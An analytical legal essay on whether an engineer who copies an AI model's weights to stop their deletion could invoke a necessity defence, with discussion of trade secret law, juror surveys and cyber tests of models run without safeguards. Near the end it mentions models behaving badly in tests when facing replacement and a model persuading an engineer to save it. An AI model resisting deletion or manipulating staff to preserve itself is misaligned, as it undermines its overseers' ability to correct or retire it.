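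A fixed date helps the engineer show an emergency only if the company intends to delete the weights. Retirement often means only that customers can no longer use a model. If the company had withdrawn the model but kept the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025, the engineer would have no emergency.

### Nobody to complain to

The court faulted Hsiung for never swearing a complaint before a magistrate. The engineer could not swear one, because deleting a model is not a crime. No animal control officer, humane society or state agency has the power to inspect how a model is treated. A California law passed in 2025 protects certain AI employees who report that their company's work poses a catastrophic danger to the public, but it does not cover reports of danger to the model.

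A private lawsuit would probably fail too. Roemer describes a 2017 case about elephants at the Los Angeles Zoo, in which the California Supreme Court held that people cannot use a civil suit to enforce the criminal law against cruelty. Someone suing on behalf of a model would not even have a criminal law to enforce.

Because there is no authority to complain to, she can more easily show that complaining was pointless. But the prosecutor can also argue that nobody enforces such a rule because the legislature never made one. There is little sign that California's lawmakers have considered the question. Their silence is weaker evidence against her than a statute authorizing deletion would be, but she can't cite it in support of her defense.

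She did have informal options. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. She could have offered to pay for the storage, or asked the company to keep the weights secure for ten years without running them. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its released models shows that an AI company can do this, and the restoration of GPT-4o in 2025 shows that public pressure sometimes works within days. An engineer would have a fairly good case on this element if she had made a written offer, gone to the board and spoken to the press, all before March 30, but a poor one if she had started copying after a single refused request.

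### The danger of a model without its safeguards

The necessity defense also fails if the act created a greater danger than it avoided. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without those protections.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested what some recent models can do with their cyber safeguards switched off. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of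 its runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" cyber rating. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

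The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also cautions that the results do not reflect public use, where safeguards are on. This doesn't help the engineer, since a stolen copy might well run without them. If she had copied a model like these, her defense would almost certainly fail on this element, because the possible death of one model would have to outweigh the risk of attacks on hospitals, banks and power companies.

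Models due for deletion are usually older, though, and the danger falls quickly with age. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network. In earlier work, AISI found that models anyone can download lagged the best ones on cyber tasks, but by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. If that gap held, a model two years behind the leaders would give criminals little they couldn't already get. AISI warns that its finding can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that came after February 2026.

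What she did with the copy matters as much as the age of the model. Once someone posts weights online, nobody can recall them. Storing them at a nonprofit is much safer, but it makes the public's safety depend on a small organization's security. With a hypothetical 2 percent chance of theft each year, the chance of a theft over 20 years is about one in three. Most of the danger would come in the first few years, before other models caught up, when a new nonprofit is also likely to be least secure.

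### Footage, a sanctuary and expert witnesses

The remaining elements are sincere belief, reasonable belief and not having helped cause the emergency. The engineer's repeated requests and the loss of her career are good evidence of sincerity. She would fail the last element only if she had helped decide to delete the model. Reasonable belief is difficult to show, because she has no good substitute for the evidence that open rescuers use.

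A video of a hen with a broken leg shows an injury that anyone can recognize. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a transcript, perhaps one in which the model begs the engineer not to let it die. The transcript would prove very little, though jurors might find it moving. Models learn from human writing, in which people often express a fear of death, and a leading question can produce a plea, as Blake Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA suggest. The prosecutor could probably get a similar model to accept deletion calmly by asking it different questions.

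The company's own research would be better evidence. If its tests had found that the model consistently avoided deletion, however researchers phrased the question, and that something inside the model resembled distress, the engineer's belief would look much more reasonable. At Ridglan Farms, too, the most important evidence came from the company's records rather than the rescuers' cameras. But the AI company's results are likely to be confidential, so including them in the film could lead to another charge.

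It is also hard to give a model the equivalent of a sanctuary. A rescued hen recovers, grows feathers and walks on grass, and the contrast with her earlier condition helps to explain why somebody took her. A model in storage does nothing, so the engineer has only preserved the possibility of a better life. The nonprofit could run the model, but it would need money and computers, the model would be harder to keep secure, and somebody at the nonprofit would have to decide what the model should spend its time doing.

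A veterinarian can tell a jury that a particular hen would have died within a day, but a consciousness researcher could say only that experts disagree about whether any model can be harmed. That testimony would still help the engineer, because a belief that respected researchers take seriously is not obviously unreasonable. A judge might admit the testimony to show what the engineer believed, even after refusing to let the jury consider necessity.

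### Whether a copy saves the original

Rescuers who carry a hen out of a barn remove the animal itself. The engineer copied the company's weights and left the originals in place, and the company deleted the originals the next day. A prosecutor could argue that she saved nothing, because what she wanted to protect no longer exists.

Her lawyer can reasonably answer that if a model is its weights, the engineer saved all of it. Two identical sets of weights behave the same way, and neither contains anything the other lacks. AI companies run many copies of a model at once and treat none of them as the original.

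The answer is weaker if what matters exists only while the model is running and is not recorded in the weights, as with a long conversation with one user. A user who had spent a year talking to a companion would get back a model with the same abilities and manner, but no trace of that year unless somebody had saved the conversations. Alexander and Simon's proposal for a reversible shutdown covers this by requiring a system's state to be stored along with its weights.

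The defense also has to keep its arguments on necessity and theft consistent. The engineer wants the jury to see the copy as the model itself when it considers necessity, but she would like to answer the theft charge by saying that it was only a copy and the company lost nothing. Both claims can be true, since the first is about what the model is and the second is about what the company owned. The prosecutor has the reverse problem, because he wants to argue that the copy was valuable property but that making it saved nothing of value.

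### Value and purpose

If the judge rejected the necessity defense, the engineer would have to contest the elements of the charges. Federal prosecutors could also bring separate charges, and the laws differ a good deal in the state of mind they require.

| Law | State of mind the prosecution must prove | Her best answer |
|---|---|---|
| California trade secret theft, Penal Code 499c | Intent to withhold control of the secret from its owner, or to appropriate it for her own or another's use | She believed the law allowed it, and nobody used the copy |
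| California computer data law, Penal Code 502 | Knowing access to a computer, followed by copying data without permission | Very little |
| Federal trade secret theft | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner would be injured | Nobody was meant to profit |
| Federal economic espionage | Intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents | No foreign government was involved |
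| Federal computer fraud | Intentional access without authorization, or beyond it | Her job gave her access to the weights |

The argument about lack of value that freed the Utah piglet rescuers may not work for an AI model, because California's trade secret law covers actual or potential value that comes from keeping information secret. A company that is about to destroy a model presumably doesn't think it is worth much, but the old weights could still help a competitor. A firm that shreds its old business plans still doesn't want a rival to read them. Since storage is so cheap, a decision to delete might even suggest that the company feared a leak. The argument also could not win the rescuer a complete acquittal, because the data law, like the trespass law in the New York hen case, has no requirement of value.

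The lack of a selfish purpose is a better defense, at least in federal court. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he wanted to build a startup there. Each espionage count carries a maximum sentence of 15 years and each trade secret count 10, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026).

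Ding's prosecutors could point to a business he hoped to build and a government that would gain from it. The engineer wanted no money and published her own name. If the nonprofit only stores the copy, it is hard to see who benefits economically. If it offered the model to the public, users would benefit because they would be getting something they once paid for. A prosecutor might also point to donations, as the Utah prosecutor did when he told jurors how much DxE had raised from its video.

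The case of Sergey Aleynikov shows that the outcome can depend on the exact wording of these laws, and that a gap in them may not last long. Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded more than 500,000 lines of the bank's trading software to a server in Germany. The trial court dismissed a computer fraud charge, but a jury convicted him on two others, and he was sentenced to 97 months in prison, according to a summary of *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reversed both convictions. It accepted that the source code was not a stolen "good." It also accepted that the code did not relate to a product made for interstate or foreign commerce, because Goldman used the system itself and had no plans to sell it.

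The ruling limited prosecutions over stolen code only for a short time, although Gruenstein (2013) recalls that commentators expected the limits to be severe. In December 2012 Congress extended the trade secret law to products and services that companies use in commerce, whether or not they sell them. The following year, in *United States v. Agrawal*, the Second Circuit upheld the convictions of a trader who had taken a bank's code on printed pages, which counted as goods. New York prosecutors charged Aleynikov again, under a state law on secret scientific material, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld his conviction.

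The engineer might still argue that a model awaiting deletion is neither used in commerce nor intended for it, but the trade secret only has to relate to a product in use, and the model's successor probably qualifies. The federal computer fraud charge is easier to resist because the US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate the statute merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. California's data law lacks this limit and covers an employee who was allowed to open a file but not to copy it, so state prosecutors would probably rely on it.

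### Mistake of law

The 2026 ruling in Hsiung's case gives the engineer another way to fight the state trade secret charge, because that crime requires specific intent. If she sincerely believed that necessity made the copying lawful, a jury could find that she lacked that intent. Without such a belief, she would have difficulty disputing intent, because her whole purpose was to take away the company's power to decide whether the model continued to exist, which is close to intending to withhold control from the owner.

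The engineer's belief would need support like the legal opinions Hsiung obtained. A careful lawyer could tell her that no California court has ruled on whether the necessity defense covers the rescue of an AI model, but could not honestly say the defense was likely to succeed. Advice that the defense is untested would tend to show that she knew she was taking a risk.

The court in *People v. Hsiung* also discussed a 1962 case about people accused of conspiring to practice medicine without a license. The trial judge had given the jury the wrong instruction about honest belief, but the California Supreme Court let the convictions stand because the evidence proved that the defendants knew they were breaking the law. A prosecutor would look for similar evidence in the engineer's training records, her emails and the confidentiality agreement she signed. The agreement alone shouldn't be decisive,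 because it shows only that she knew the company forbade copying. The film could do more damage if she calls herself a thief with a good reason or says she is ready to go to prison, because jurors will then doubt that she thought the copying was legal.

California also lets people accused of theft argue that they took property openly under a sincere claim of right. Open rescuers' honesty would help them under this defense, but people who conceal the taking while it happens can't use it. The engineer would also have to believe that she or the nonprofit had a right to the weights, but her actual claim is that nobody had a right to destroy them.

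None of this helps with the data charge, which requires only that she knew what she was doing. The most likely result is therefore a split verdict like Adam Durand's in New York, with an acquittal or a deadlock on theft and a conviction on the data charge. The data offense sounds less serious than theft, but under California's data law it can still be a felony carrying a sentence of up to three years.

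### What surveys suggest about jurors

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, reports surveys of representative samples of Americans. In 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

If jurors were drawn at random from that population, there would be about a 93 percent chance that at least one of twelve thought some AI was sentient, and about a one in 240 million chance that all twelve did. Criminal verdicts in California must be unanimous, so a hung jury seems a more realistic hope for the engineer than an acquittal based on the model's sentience. However, the prosecutor would question potential jurors and try to remove the sympathetic ones. A juror could also believe that some AI is sentient without believing that this model is,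 or without thinking that sentience excuses taking a company's property.

Whether people attribute experience to AI models depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale, and two-thirds gave it more than the lowest rating. A lawyer would do better to ask jurors whether they could rule out that the model felt anything than whether it was sentient.

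Belief in AI sentience doesn't necessarily make people want to protect AI. In the survey by Anthis and colleagues, 69 percent supported banning sentient AI, and jurors who see such systems as a threat might be relieved that the company deleted one. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked respondents to assume that AI systems had subjective experience. More supported than opposed protecting the systems' welfare, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

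These surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and many more people now use much more capable models, so attitudes may have changed in either direction. None included a question about a defendant who had copied a model. Jurors who pitied the engineer's model might look for a legal reason to acquit, like the one the Utah jurors found in the piglets' value, but the data charge would not give them one.

### The best case for each side

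The defense's most persuasive argument is that if the engineer was right about the model, doing nothing would have caused permanent harm, whereas if she was wrong, her mistake can be undone. In that case, the company lost control of an old file for a while, and a judge can order the nonprofit to destroy it.

She could make this argument much stronger by giving the copy to the court instead of a nonprofit. *Lovercamp* required an escaped prisoner to report to the authorities as soon as he was safe, and a person who breaks a dog out of a hot car in California must hand it over to an officer. If she asked a judge to hold the weights until somebody decided what should happen to them, she would answer most of the concern about danger. She would also show that she wanted to prevent the deletion and not to keep the model for herself or her cause.

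The prosecution's best reply is that her reasoning has no natural limit. The chance that a model is conscious may never fall to zero, so every employee with access to the weights would always have an excuse to copy them, even if the model could break into hardened networks. The excuse would also cover someone whom the model had persuaded. Some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and a capable system trying to avoid deletion could win over a sympathetic engineer by telling her what she needed to hear, so her sincerity would not be a safeguard.

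The prosecution's argument seems decisive if the model is recent and capable. It is much less persuasive if the model is old, comparable models are free to download, and the copy is in a judge's custody. Even then, the court would probably refuse the necessity defense because no California law treats deleting a model as an evil. The engineer's best arguments would then matter mainly at sentencing, or to a legislature deciding whether to require companies to store a model for some years before deleting it.
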